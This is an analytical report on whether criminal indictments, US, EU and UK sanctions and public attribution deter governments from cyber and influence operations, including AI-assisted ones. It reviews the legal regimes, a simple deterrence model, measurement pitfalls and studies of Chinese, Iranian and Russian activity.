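# Do indictments and sanctions deter governments from misusing AI for foreign influence?

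## What are these measures, and how are they supposed to deter a state?

An influence operation is an attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them through fake news sites, fake social media accounts and leaks of stolen documents, and some now use AI to write posts and make pictures. Since 2014 the United States has responded to hostile state activity online by charging the people it holds responsible, freezing their assets and publicly accusing their governments. The European Union and the United Kingdom later created their own sanctions regimes.

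Governments have used nearly all of these measures against one Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad. In October 2020 thousands of American voters received emails that appeared to come from the far-right Proud Boys and threatened Democrats who did not vote for Donald Trump. On 18 November 2021 US prosecutors charged two of the company's contractors, Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, over that campaign. The same day the US Treasury sanctioned the company and six people connected with it. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the company went on to mount cyber-attacks and information manipulation campaigns against the newspaper Charlie Hebdo in 2023 and the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games in 2024. The EU sanctioned it in March 2026.

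These dates alone don't show whether the American measures worked. Iran may have run fewer or weaker campaigns than it would have without them, or it may have ignored them. The question is whether charges, sanctions and public accusations change what a government decides to do, and whether they could discourage one from using AI in such campaigns. The AI systems that matter most here are frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. An operator with access to one can produce fluent posts in a language that nobody on the staff speaks. The law is much the same with or without AI, because prosecutors and sanctions officials act on the deception, interference or hacking, whatever tool the operator used.

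### Indictments

A federal indictment begins with investigators, usually from the FBI, who link a particular person to a particular act. Prosecutors take the evidence to a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret and hear only the prosecution's side. If at least twelve find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed this crime, they return an indictment and a court can issue an arrest warrant. A judge may keep the indictment sealed for a while in the hope that the suspect travels to a country that would hand him over to the United States. Publishing it makes that much less likely, because the suspect then knows to avoid those countries.

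A bare indictment is a public criminal charge against a person abroad who is unlikely ever to be arrested or tried. Federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so the case stops at the charge if the person's home government refuses to hand them over. Russia, China and Iran routinely refuse when the defendant is one of their own officers.

An indictment requires only probable cause, but in practice the Justice Department holds itself to a higher standard, which gives its accusations their weight. In *Attribution by Indictment* (2019), the law professor Keitner cites the department's manual, which requires prosecutors to believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to win a conviction and sustain it on appeal. Indictments also omit the degrees of confidence that intelligence agencies attach to their judgments.

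No federal statute makes it a crime to run an influence operation as such, and lying about politics is mostly lawful, so prosecutors charge the deceptions around the campaign instead. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three Russian companies over the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organization whose staff posed online as Americans. The main count was conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors argued that the defendants, by hiding that they were foreign, obstructed the agencies that oversee foreign campaign spending, the registration of foreign agents and the granting of visas. Some defendants also faced fraud and identity theft counts because they had opened accounts in the names of real people. The two Emennet Pasargad contractors were charged with voter intimidation and sending threats, and Kazemi also faced computer fraud counts. In September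 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with conspiring to launder money and to evade the law on registering as foreign agents.

AI may slightly shorten this list of charges. An operator who can generate a convincing American face and life story has less need to steal a real person's name. Without that theft, the identity theft charge would not apply, but the conspiracy charge still would.

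American prosecutors first used indictments this way against hackers. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges of 31 counts each against five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese People's Liberation Army for breaking into US companies. Two years earlier US officials had taken proof of the hacking to their counterparts in Beijing, and President Obama had raised it with President Xi, so the indictment made a private complaint public. China called the allegations fabricated and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues. Keitner counts more than a dozen such indictments between 2014 and 2019, ten of them in 2018, implicating China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The United States still uses such indictments, and not only for what states do online. The US Department of Justice's *Members of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged with Conspiring to Finance Terrorism*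 (2026) announced charges against five people over alleged attacks and murders for Russian intelligence.

### Treasury designations

A sanctions designation is an official listing that freezes a person's or organisation's assets and bars others from dealing with them. In the United States it needs no judge or jury. Under a 1977 law, the president declares a national emergency and issues an executive order defining the conduct that qualifies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then decides, in consultation with the State and Justice Departments, who meets the criteria and adds them to its list. Americans must immediately block any of the listed person's property they hold and stop doing business with them. The block also covers companies at least half owned by listed persons. Banks in other countries tend to do the same because they need access to dollars.

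Two executive orders matter most for influence operations. The first, Executive Order 13694, was signed by President Obama in April 2015 and targeted "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities", such as damaging critical infrastructure or stealing trade secrets. It did not originally cover election interference. In December 2016, after Russian military intelligence had hacked and leaked Democratic Party emails, Obama amended the order to cover people who tamper with or misappropriate information to interfere with an election. He used it the next day to sanction Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and its domestic security service, the FSB. The amended order still applied only to cyber-enabled activities.

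Executive Order 13848, which President Trump signed in September 2018, dropped that requirement. It covers covert, deceptive or unlawful acts by foreign governments, or by people working for them, that aim to influence a US federal election or undermine confidence in it. Within 45 days of an election, the director of national intelligence must assess whether a foreign government interfered. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security then have another 45 days to report on the effect on election systems and campaigns, and the Treasury imposes sanctions on those responsible. The Treasury used this order against Emennet Pasargad a year after the emails. It moved much faster over the 2024 election. On the last day of that year, the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* announced sanctions on a body under Iran's Revolutionary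 Guards, and on a Moscow organisation affiliated with the GRU and its director.

The election order, though, covers only interference in American federal elections. Sanctions over a covert campaign to turn Americans against aid to Ukraine in a year without an election would need another legal basis, such as the separate orders against Russia.

### The EU and UK regimes

The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, created a sanctions regime for cyber-attacks in May 2019. According to the Council's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks*, the regime covers actual and attempted external attacks that threaten the EU or its member states. An attack counts as external if it starts abroad, uses infrastructure abroad, or has attackers or backers who operate from abroad. The state functions the regime protects include public elections. The Council can list attackers and anyone who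 gave them money, technology or other support. Listing freezes their assets in the EU, bars anyone there from providing them with funds, and bans individuals from entering.

The EU is slow to impose cyber sanctions. Lausberg (2026), in *Cyber sanctions*, a brief for the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, traces the delay to attribution. Each member state decides for itself whom to blame, their intelligence services differ widely in ability, and many will not share what they know. EU sanctions listings therefore rely on open sources, which makes them harder to defend in court. All 27 governments then have to agree. The EU took until 2025 to sanction the Russian operatives who attacked Estonian ministries in 2020.

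By early 2026, nearly seven years after setting up the regime, the EU had listed only 17 individuals and four entities. The list then grew from 21 names to 39 within the year.

| Date | Individuals | Entities | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 (first listings) | 6 | 3 | Chinese, Russian and North Korean hackers and organisations |
| Before March 2026 | 17 | 4 | |
| 16 March 2026 | 19 | 7 | Two Chinese companies, Emennet Pasargad, two individuals |
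| 13 July 2026 | 27 | 11 | Russian intelligence officers, criminals, hacktivists and firms that helped them |
| 16 November 2026 | 27 | 12 | NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group |

The March figures come from Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack*. The July increase comes from the regulation summarised in *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. The November total is the July figure plus the one entity listed for cyber-attacks in the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

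Integrity Technology Group, one of the two Chinese firms, supplied tools that helped hackers get into more than 65,000 devices in six member states between 2022 and 2023. The other, Anxun Information Technology, sold hacking services. The first round of EU sanctions had already included a Tianjin technology company, according to White & Case's *EU designates nine persons for malicious cyber-attacks threatening the EU* (2020). It was listed over Operation Cloud Hopper, a hacking campaign that security researchers traced to a Chinese group they call APT10. Many of the names in that round had already appeared in US indictments, according to Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime*. Zhang Shilong, one of the two Chinese men named in Hughes Hubbard's *First Ever EU Economic Sanctions Adopted Following Cyber Attacks*, had faced US charges since December 2018.

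The cyber regime covers influence operations only when they involve hacking, so a company that did nothing except run thousands of fake accounts would fall outside it. Emennet Pasargad qualified because it got into a French subscriber database and offered the data for sale, took over advertising billboards to spread disinformation during the Olympics, and compromised a Swedish text-message service.

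The EU has closed that gap for Russia. On 8 October 2024 it set up a separate regime against Russian destabilisation. According to *Russian hybrid threats*, from the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS), the regime can target "foreign information manipulation and interference", the EU's term for most of what influence operations do. On 16 November 2026 the EU used it against the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company, and 24 people who work for it. The Council accused the agency of running campaigns directed and funded by the Russian Presidential Administration, including during the 2024 European elections. This list is now much the larger of the two. After that round it had 111 individuals and 21 entities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). Neither regime would cover a Chinese firm that ran fake accounts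 for Beijing but hacked nobody.

Britain's cyber regime dates from 2020, when the country was leaving EU sanctions law. The foreign secretary alone decides whom to list, based on whether a person has been involved in the kinds of cyber activity the regulations describe. The consequences go slightly beyond the EU's, since a listed person can also lose the right to direct a British company, according to the UK government's *Cyber sanctions* guidance. The rules bind everyone in the UK, as well as British companies and nationals anywhere in the world, and a serious breach carries up to seven years in prison. Lausberg estimates that by March 2026 Britain had listed about 82 individuals and 13 entities, more than four times the EU's total.

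The British list also includes more enablers than the EU's, meaning the businesses and people that supply an operation with hosting, payments, accounts or staff. In November 2025 Britain and its partners listed Media Land, a Russian "bulletproof" hosting company, one that keeps its customers online despite complaints. The EU's earlier listings had mostly named operatives, who act on a state's orders and under its protection, and Lausberg thinks this limited the listings' effect. The EU's July 2026 round moved towards the British model.

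### Public attribution

Public attribution is a public statement by a government or company that a named state or group carried out an operation. It has no legal consequences of its own and does not have to meet a court's standard of proof, so it is quick to issue but easy to doubt. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures in December 2014, many commentators refused to believe it. Keitner thinks only the 2018 criminal charges against a named North Korean programmer settled the argument.

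Governments now tend to combine the measures. On 13 July 2026 the EU publicly blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for espionage and sabotage against EU member states and sanctioned nine individuals and four entities. According to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), this was the first time the EU had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel with the UK.

Social media platforms, security firms and AI developers also publish reports on state-backed operations that they have found among their own users or customers, often naming the country and sometimes the contractor. Companies cannot freeze bank accounts, but they can close the user accounts an operation depends on, which U.S. prosecutors cannot do directly. They also see things that governments miss. Governments probably have the advantage in the hardest cases. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whose work on attribution Keitner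 draws on, argued that only states have the resources to trace the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

### Deterrence, disruption and signalling

Officials often describe all of these measures as deterrence. The word covers several different effects, and a measure can produce one without the others.

Indictments and sanctions are mostly meant as deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening consequences for it. The US National Cyber Strategy of September 2018 promised to deter malicious actors by "imposing costs on them and their sponsors", with prosecutions and economic sanctions among the tools. Criminal lawyers distinguish specific deterrence, which works on the person who has already offended, from general deterrence, which works on everyone else who might. The distinction matters here because the defendant and the decision-maker are different people.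 A young programmer may well hesitate to take a job that will keep him out of Europe for life, but his ministry can hire someone else.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it less likely to succeed. A government that expects a platform to delete its fake accounts within a day has less reason to create them, whether or not anyone punishes it. The same logic applies when an AI company refuses service to an operation.

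Disruption makes an operation slower, more expensive or riskier without changing the state's desire to run it. If a sanctioned hosting company loses its bank, its customers have to move, which takes time and money. Keitner includes disruption in the "coercive" function of indictments. Even without an arrest, the investigation yields technical details that let possible targets protect themselves and give the Treasury grounds for sanctions. Lausberg thinks sanctions alone are unlikely to change the behaviour of determined state-backed attackers, though they can restrict money flows and expose networks. But he found little evidence that the EU's cyber sanctions had disrupted anyone much, and hardly any data on frozen assets.

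Signalling is aimed at an audience other than the offender. When the United States charged two APT10 hackers in December 2018, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) issued their own statements condemning the group. Keitner concludes that America's allies and its own public may be the most important audience, since the four accused governments do not care much about public shaming. If that is right, an indictment can achieve its purpose without changing the accused state's behaviour.

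### When punishment deters

Only punishment and denial can change a government's decision in advance. Simple arithmetic shows what must be true for punishment to do so. Suppose a government expects a benefit B from an operation. If it goes ahead, it will suffer a penalty C with probability p1. If it holds back, it may still suffer the same penalty, with probability p0, because its rivals are punishing it for something else or blame it for an operation it did not run.

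Going ahead is then worth B − p1 × C on average, and holding back is worth −p0 × C. Holding back is the better choice when B − p1 × C is less than −p0 × C, which rearranges to:

B < (p1 − p0) × C

Deterrence depends on how much a state's own conduct changes its chance of being punished, multiplied by the size of the punishment.

As an example with invented numbers, an operation would bring a government a benefit of 8 and a 0.6 chance of a penalty of 20. If its chance of the penalty without acting (p0) is 0.1, the right-hand side is (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10. That is more than 8, so the government holds back. If p0 rises to 0.5 while the penalty and its chance of following the operation stay the same, the right-hand side falls to (0.6 − 0.5) × 20 = 2, and the government goes ahead.

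A government facing p0 = 0.5 resembles a state already under heavy sanctions for other reasons, as Russia is over Ukraine and Iran over its nuclear programme. Such a state expects more sanctions whatever it does online. In the example, raising the penalty alone would deter it only if C exceeded 80, four times the original. Raising the chance of punishment alone would require p1 above 0.9, which means catching and punishing nearly every operation. Once p0 reaches 0.6, even certain punishment with a penalty of 20 is not enough.

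Each measure changes a different part of the inequality. Good attribution raises p1, because a government that has seen its officers' names and photographs in a court filing must expect to get caught again. Detection alone does little if the penalty is small, and for a bare indictment C may be close to zero for the ministry, since the penalty falls on the individual. Keitner thinks economic sanctions are more likely to pressure a regime, provided that Washington will accept the damage to its own trade. Denial reduces B, on the left-hand side.

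Delay weakens deterrence in a way the formula does not make explicit. A sanctions listing issued five years after an attack, alongside dozens of other names, hardly looks like a response to that attack. The targeted government could reasonably attribute it to general hostility, which in the model means that p1 and p0 have moved closer together.

The model is simplified. It treats the government as a single calculating actor and the penalty as fixed, although each new round of sanctions probably hurts less than the one before. It also leaves out the possibility that an American accusation helps a leader at home.

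Despite these objections, lowering p0 still helps as much as raising p1 by the same amount, so a credible promise to ease the pressure on a government that stops deters as much as a matching increase in the threat. American sanctions stay in place until the Treasury removes a name or the president ends the order behind it. EU listings lapse unless the Council renews them, which gives it a regular occasion to remove someone. Its latest extension of the cyber measures runs to 18 May 2027.

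## How could anyone tell whether a state was deterred?

When deterrence works, a government decides against an operation, and outsiders cannot see that decision. To fill in the inequality above, an analyst would have to know what benefit a ministry expected, what penalty it feared, and how likely it thought the penalty was with and without the operation. Only a few officials know those things, and they have good reason to deny that foreign pressure influenced them. Everyone else has to work from detected operations and the dates when governments announced charges or sanctions.

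Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, write that scholars and practitioners still disagree about how effective cyber deterrence is. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust those two kinds of record.

### Counting only what gets caught

Recorded operations can fall after an indictment even if the state runs as many as before. Suppose a state runs 100 operations a year, and platforms, security firms and intelligence agencies find 60 of them, so the public record shows 60. Prosecutors charge some of the operators and publish what investigators learned about their methods. The operators then drop the tools described in the indictment, rent new servers and change how they open accounts. The next year the state again runs 100 operations, but outsiders find only 30, so the record shows half as many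 as the year before.

The arithmetic is simple:

observed operations = real operations × detection rate

When the number of recorded operations falls, an analyst cannot tell whether the state ran fewer operations or a smaller share was detected. If the detection rate in the second year could lie anywhere between 30% and 60%, then 30 recorded operations could mean any actual number from 50 to 100, so the indictment could have been anything from very successful to useless.

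The error can also hide a success. Suppose the charges persuade the state to cut back from 100 operations to 70, while the published evidence helps defenders recognise the group's work and detection rises from 40% to 60%. The number of detected operations then rises from 40 to 42. Something like this could easily happen, since *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) includes helping defenders among the uses of an indictment. An indictment therefore changes the detection rate that analysts rely on to measure its effect, and nobody knows in advance whether that rate will rise or fall.

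AI may make it even harder to tell whether a state was deterred. Investigators have caught many fake accounts because they posted identical text, and a language model can word every post differently. If a state-backed operation switched from an AI company's service to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a company that counts such operations on its service would record one fewer, even though the posts might continue exactly as before.

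Incident counts also depend on definitions. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium led by Heidelberg University, maintains a public database of more than 4,000 incidents, each coded in 60 categories, according to *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)* by the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank in the consortium. Under EuRepoC's (2023) codebook, an incident qualifies only if it affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, and a foiled attempt qualifies only if the attackers first got into the network. The database would therefore leave out a network of ten thousand fake accounts that hacked nobody. It would also leave out attacks that better defences kept out entirely, so the count can fall because more attacks fail, even if attackers are trying just as hard.

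The 2025 figures show how much depends on what one counts. They come from *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026), except for the percentages in the last column, which are calculated from the other figures.

| EuRepoC's records | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations against EU targets | 211 | 179 | −15% |
| EU targets affected | 357 | 388 | +9% |
| EU operations at the two highest intensity levels | 18 | 11 | −39% |
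| Operations against targets outside the EU | 583 | 480 | −18% |
| Non-EU targets affected | 1,045 | 824 | −21% |

Officials could cite the first row to defend the EU's record, since 2025 was the first year since the pandemic in which EuRepoC tracked fewer operations against the EU than the year before. Critics could cite the second row. The average operation hit about 2.2 EU targets in 2025, up from about 1.7 in 2024, partly because attackers went after digital suppliers that serve many customers at once. Operations also fell slightly faster in the rest of the world, which one would not expect if European measures had caused the decline. The three rounds of listings that took the EU's cyber sanctions list from 21 names to 39 came in 2026, after the decline. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2024* reported a 16% rise in operations against EU targets, so the 2025 total may simply be a return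 to the 2023 level.

Chinese activity is even harder to interpret. Only 4 of the 34 operations that EuRepoC attributed to China in 2025 targeted EU member states. Bendiek and colleagues, who work on the database every day, think that missing disclosures and attributions probably hide a large share of the victims. Chinese hackers often exploit one flaw in widely used software to reach organisations on several continents, and EuRepoC can record such a campaign only as a single operation against broad sectors. But the researchers also think China may be showing restraint towards the EU, and they cannot choose between the two explanations.

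### Changing hands

A state can also drop out of the statistics by changing who does the work. This is one form of displacement, a shift to other people, names, tools or targets after one route is blocked. Bendiek and Bund (2025), in *Das Janus-Prinzip* ("The Janus Principle"), trace nearly three quarters of the publicly reported state-backed cyber operations since 2000 to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. But state groups account for less than a third of all the politically significant operations in EuRepoC's data, and the line between state and non-state groups is blurred. Russia shelters criminal groups, and its intelligence services draw on them in return. China's Ministry of State Security buys break-ins from a network of private companies. If a ministry under sanctions moved a tenth of its work from its own officers to contractors, the number of operations attributed to the state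 could drop with no change for the victims.

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) illustrates the difficulty. It appeared in March 2022 and carries out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they stop responding. Analysts at first mostly took its members for patriotic volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners stated that a Russian centre acting for the Kremlin had set up the group, and that the centre's staff had helped select its targets. Three years of what had looked like private activism were now attributed to the Russian state.

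Police had already tried to shut the group down between 14 and 17 July 2025, when authorities in eleven European countries and the United States damaged its infrastructure, arrested two people in France and Spain and secured seven arrest warrants. The group went quiet until 23 July, then returned more active than before, with more attacks on critical infrastructure. Anyone assessing the operation on 22 July would have judged it a complete success.

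### Who gets charged, and when

Hinck and Maurer note that prosecutors need evidence they can show in public, whereas much of what governments know about foreign hackers comes from intelligence that a court would not admit or that would reveal a source. Indictments therefore disproportionately name people whom somebody had already exposed. Exposed operators have to replace their tools, whether the exposure came from a grand jury or from a security company's blog. If their activity drops after an indictment, the drop might have happened without any charge.

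Timing causes a related error. Suppose a group's output varies between 5 and 15 operations a year because of factors such as staffing and its sponsors' priorities. Officials feel most pressure to act after a year with 15, when victims complain most. The next year will probably have fewer operations whatever officials do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any response to a crisis look effective.

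Attacks sometimes stop well before a government responds to them. Iranian hackers flooded the websites of major American banks between 2011 and 2013. According to Hinck and Maurer, the indictment that followed in March 2016 was largely a response to banks' demands for some kind of public action. The attacks had been over for more than two years by then, so their absence afterward is not evidence that the indictment worked.

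Combining charges with sanctions may be sensible policy, but it also makes the effect of each hard to measure. Both came on the same day in the case of Emennet Pasargad, so researchers could not tell from any later change in the company's behaviour how much each had contributed. To do that, they would need to compare it with a similar Iranian company that had faced only one of the two.

These difficulties make it harder to show that deterrence worked than to show that it failed completely. One confirmed operation after an indictment proves that the state did not stop, but even many confirmed operations cannot prove that it did not slow down, because nobody knows how many it would otherwise have run. The continued Russian campaigns are therefore weaker evidence that deterrence failed than they seem.

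### What two studies of American indictments found

Hinck and Maurer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assembled the first of the main datasets. They looked for criminal charges since 2014 that accused a foreign state of involvement in hacking or influence operations, or gave good reason to suspect it. They found 24 cases, with 195 counts against 93 foreign nationals. Seven cases involved Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Sixteen came under the Trump administration. Keitner's tally for roughly the same period was only "more than a dozen", probably in part because it left out Syria and because Hinck and Maurer included cases in which they inferred the state's role.

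Hinck and Maurer found that only six of the 93 people charged had been arrested. That figure measures the risk to an individual hacker, not the consequences for a government. They write that the effect of the charges on adversary states "remains unclear". They observe that Russia kept targeting Western politicians and infrastructure and that China kept stealing intellectual property. But they designed the study to describe and classify the charges, with case studies of each country, and it has no comparison group from which to estimate an effect. They defend indictments mainly as a way to disrupt hackers over time, which they call "persistent enforcement".

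*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen 2022), a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the bolder claim that indictments alone can deter some cyberattackers. Nguyen's theory draws on criminologists' work on informal sanctions, meaning the social harm an accusation does, as opposed to a prison sentence. An indictment publicly labels a hacker a criminal. In her account, the label destroys the status that some hackers attack to gain, and for those who attack for the thrill, the harm may outweigh the fun. It should make little difference to those who attack for money, because they can still spend it. Nguyen extends the theory to governments, which care about their standing and lose some of it when an accusation becomes known worldwide.

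She tests this with case studies from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, drawn from a dataset of indictments under the main federal computer-crime statute. Some cases fit well. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals money for the regime, continued despite indictments. The steep decline in Chinese attacks coincided with the May 2014 indictment of the five army officers, whom she regards as prestige-seekers.

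The argument depends on the attackers' motives, which Nguyen had to infer from their behaviour, and many attacks fit more than one motive. The Chinese officers were accused of stealing secrets from American manufacturers. Nguyen treats the theft as a quest for prestige because Beijing sees scientific and business development as marks of national standing, but stolen industrial secrets are also worth a lot of money. Classifying the officers as profit-seekers would turn the theory's most important success into a counterexample, because under the theory indictments don't deter profit-seekers.

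The SamSam case has the same weakness. Nguyen classes the Iranians behind SamSam as thrill-seekers and reports that their attacks halted immediately after the charges became public. SamSam was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers may well have been partly after thrills, but extortion is a very clear sign of a financial motive.

Nguyen's treatment of hackers who keep hacking is more troubling. She finds that Chinese attackers shifted from seeking status to seeking profit, and presents this as proof of general deterrence. It may be, but it could also be displacement, or state hackers earning money on the side. If hackers who stop count as deterred, and those who continue for money count as evidence that indictments have made status-seeking unattractive, few outcomes could count against the theory.

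Nguyen reports that an international coalition failed to deter APT40, a Chinese hacking group, although widespread condemnation ought to damage a government's standing. She also concludes that indictments of Russian state actors did not deter disinformation campaigns, which is the dissertation's most relevant result for influence operations.

One of her side arguments fits the inequality in the previous section. She concludes from an Iranian case that imposing sanctions too early undermines an indictment, because the accused then have nothing more to fear, and that threatening sanctions deters better than imposing them. The logic is sound, but one case cannot show that the order of the measures caused the failure.

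Nguyen writes that existing data suggest indictments may have contributed to deterrence but that "causality has not been rigorously proven". Her own study does not prove it either, because her dataset includes only people whom prosecutors charged and has no comparison group of similar hackers whom they did not charge. Her cases can support the claim that some attacks stopped soon after some indictments, but not that motive explains which ones stopped.

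### The European evidence

Researchers in Europe have started with the incidents instead. In August 2025 Bendiek and her SWP colleague Jonas Hemmelskamp published *EU Cyber Posture: Why Cyber Deterrence does not work (yet)*, a working paper that EuRepoC describes as an empirical analysis of the relationship between deterrence measures and the growth of cyber incidents. They compared the two and found that incidents kept rising. According to the summary Bendiek shared, deterrence alone "fails to change attacker behavior" and resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, matters most.

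The conclusion may be right, but a rising count of incidents is weak support for it. Governments take more measures when they suffer more attacks, so measures and incidents would rise together even if each measure prevented a few attacks. Recorded incidents also increase when victims report more and investigators look harder. Still, the trend makes it hard to believe that European measures had a large, quick effect, since detection would have had to improve enormously to hide one.

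EuRepoC also reported in February 2025 that the rate of political responses did not rise steadily with the intensity of the operation. This suggests why European measures would have deterred little in any case. A state that attacked harder would not reliably face a stronger reaction, so it had little reason to limit its attacks. If heavier attacks had reliably drawn heavier penalties, researchers could also have checked whether attackers learned to stay below a certain level.

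Much of the European literature does not assess whether such measures work. *Right Thoughts Right Words Right Actions* (2024), EuRepoC's study of how the EU has applied its diplomatic responses to cyber-attacks, covers 243 measures taken between October 2017 and May 2023 but expressly does not assess their general effectiveness. Bendiek and Bund call the effect of those responses highly disputed. They recommend that the EU rely less on attribution and sanctions and do more to break up the criminal servers and services that attackers use, which doesn't require knowing who the attackers are.

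### What a stronger test looks like

Criminologists have used a better method to study a smaller-scale kind of cyber deterrence. In 2021 and 2022, police in six European countries bought Google adverts aimed at young people who might launch DDoS attacks. Anyone who searched for phrases such as "how to ddos" or "free booter" (a booter is a website that launches attacks for a fee) might see a notice that such attacks are illegal, with a link to a police page about the law and about legitimate careers in security. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested whether seven of these campaigns reduced attacks.

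Their design, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that received a measure with the change over the same weeks in similar places that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly attacks fall from 1,000 to 900 in a country with adverts and from 1,000 to 800 in neighbouring countries without them. The fall in the neighbouring countries indicates what would have happened without the adverts. So although attacks fell in the country with adverts, it had 100 more than expected, or 12.5% more.

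Moneva and Leukfeldt applied this to Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, drawing their comparison countries from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Their basic model was:

log(attacks) = country effect + week effect + β × campaign + error

The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as Germany having more attacks than Finland. The week effect accounts for anything that affected every country at once, such as school holidays. "Campaign" equals 1 in the weeks and places where adverts ran and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the adverts. As a percentage change, that effect is (e^β − 1) × 100.

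The data were far better than anything available on state operations. Researchers at Cambridge had set up about 100 sensors that pose as the kind of server attackers use to amplify their traffic. The sensors recorded 2,061,759 attacks on the twelve countries, whether or not the victims reported them.

The results were still mixed. Five of the seven campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks rose by 29.6% relative to the comparison countries during the second Dutch campaign, and fell by 36.1% in Portugal. If no campaign had any effect and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 30%, and the chance of two would be about 4%. Something therefore probably did change in one of those countries, though the adverts may not have caused it. The Portuguese result also depended on the choice of model. A second model, which compared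 each week with the one just before the campaign, mostly showed increases in Portugal because that reference week had unusually few attacks.

Even with data on two million attacks, the method depends on two assumptions. The first is that attacks in treated and untreated countries followed the same trend beforehand. Where the trends differed, the researchers dropped comparison countries until they matched. The second is that many people attack targets in their own country, because the decoys record the victim's country, not the attacker's. For one booter, 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands (48.1%) came from within the country, which Moneva and Leukfeldt describe as anecdotal evidence.

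They also had to explain why an earlier study of British adverts had found a clear and lasting reduction. One possibility they raise is that British police were visiting potential offenders at home during the same period, so the reduction may have been due to the visits. Even in a campaign aimed at teenagers, it is hard to separate the effects of measures taken at the same time.

Nobody has run a comparable test on states, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A researcher would need governments that resemble Russia or Iran but have not faced American charges, and hardly any governments resemble them. An indictment of Chinese officers is also meant to be noticed by Russia and Iran, and if it deterred all three governments equally, a comparison between them would show no effect.

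There are also too few decisions to separate deterrence from chance. DDoS attacks reflect the separate choices of thousands of people, so luck tends to average out. A state's influence operations may depend on a handful of officials, and a new boss or a foreign war can change them more than any court filing. Researchers also have no equivalent of the Cambridge decoy servers, which work because attackers scan the internet for any machine they can use. An influence operation chooses its audience, so a decoy would have to convincingly imitate an electorate.

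Researchers could get better evidence without a perfect experiment. Within one country, they could compare units that prosecutors named with units that they did not, though the named ones will have been easier to catch. They could check whether the same change appears in the records of organisations that detect operations in different ways, since operators who evade a security company's software may still show up in an intelligence agency's intercepts. They could also check whether the people and budgets moved elsewhere, which leaked documents or later indictments sometimes reveal. The fall in Chinese intrusions after 2014 is the place to start, because many different observers were tracking them.

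## Did charges and threatened sanctions reduce Chinese hacking?

Recorded Chinese break-ins at American and other foreign organisations fell by about 90% between 2014 and 2016, after an indictment, a threat of sanctions and a promise by China's president, Xi Jinping. This is the best evidence for deterrence. But Xi was also purging and reorganising the army at the time, which could explain some of the fall, and by 2018 American officials were again complaining of Chinese theft on a huge scale.

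### From the indictment to the agreement

The United States objected only to hacking in which Chinese officers stole from companies to help Chinese competitors. It accepts that governments spy on each other, and does so itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one of the five officers charged in May 2014 stole pipe designs for nuclear plants that Westinghouse was building in China. Another took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case, at about the time US officials found that Chinese firms were selling solar products in America below fair value.

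In September 2015, more than a year after the charges, Groll (2015) wrote that there was little evidence they had altered Chinese behaviour. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the indictment had been "tremendously effective" at irritating Beijing, but he also described widespread dissatisfaction with the failure of American deterrence.

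By then the administration had turned to sanctions, which Obama's April 2015 order allowed it to impose for stealing trade secrets. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit, officials were debating whether to use such sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals (Hackett, 2015, *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage*).

PBS reported that once those plans appeared in the press, Beijing sent a delegation under Meng Jianzhu, the senior Communist Party official in charge of law enforcement, to work out a deal. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said the threat of sanctions had led the Chinese to negotiate. VOA (2015) reported that by 16 September an unnamed official was saying the White House would not announce sanctions before the visit and might not do so afterwards.

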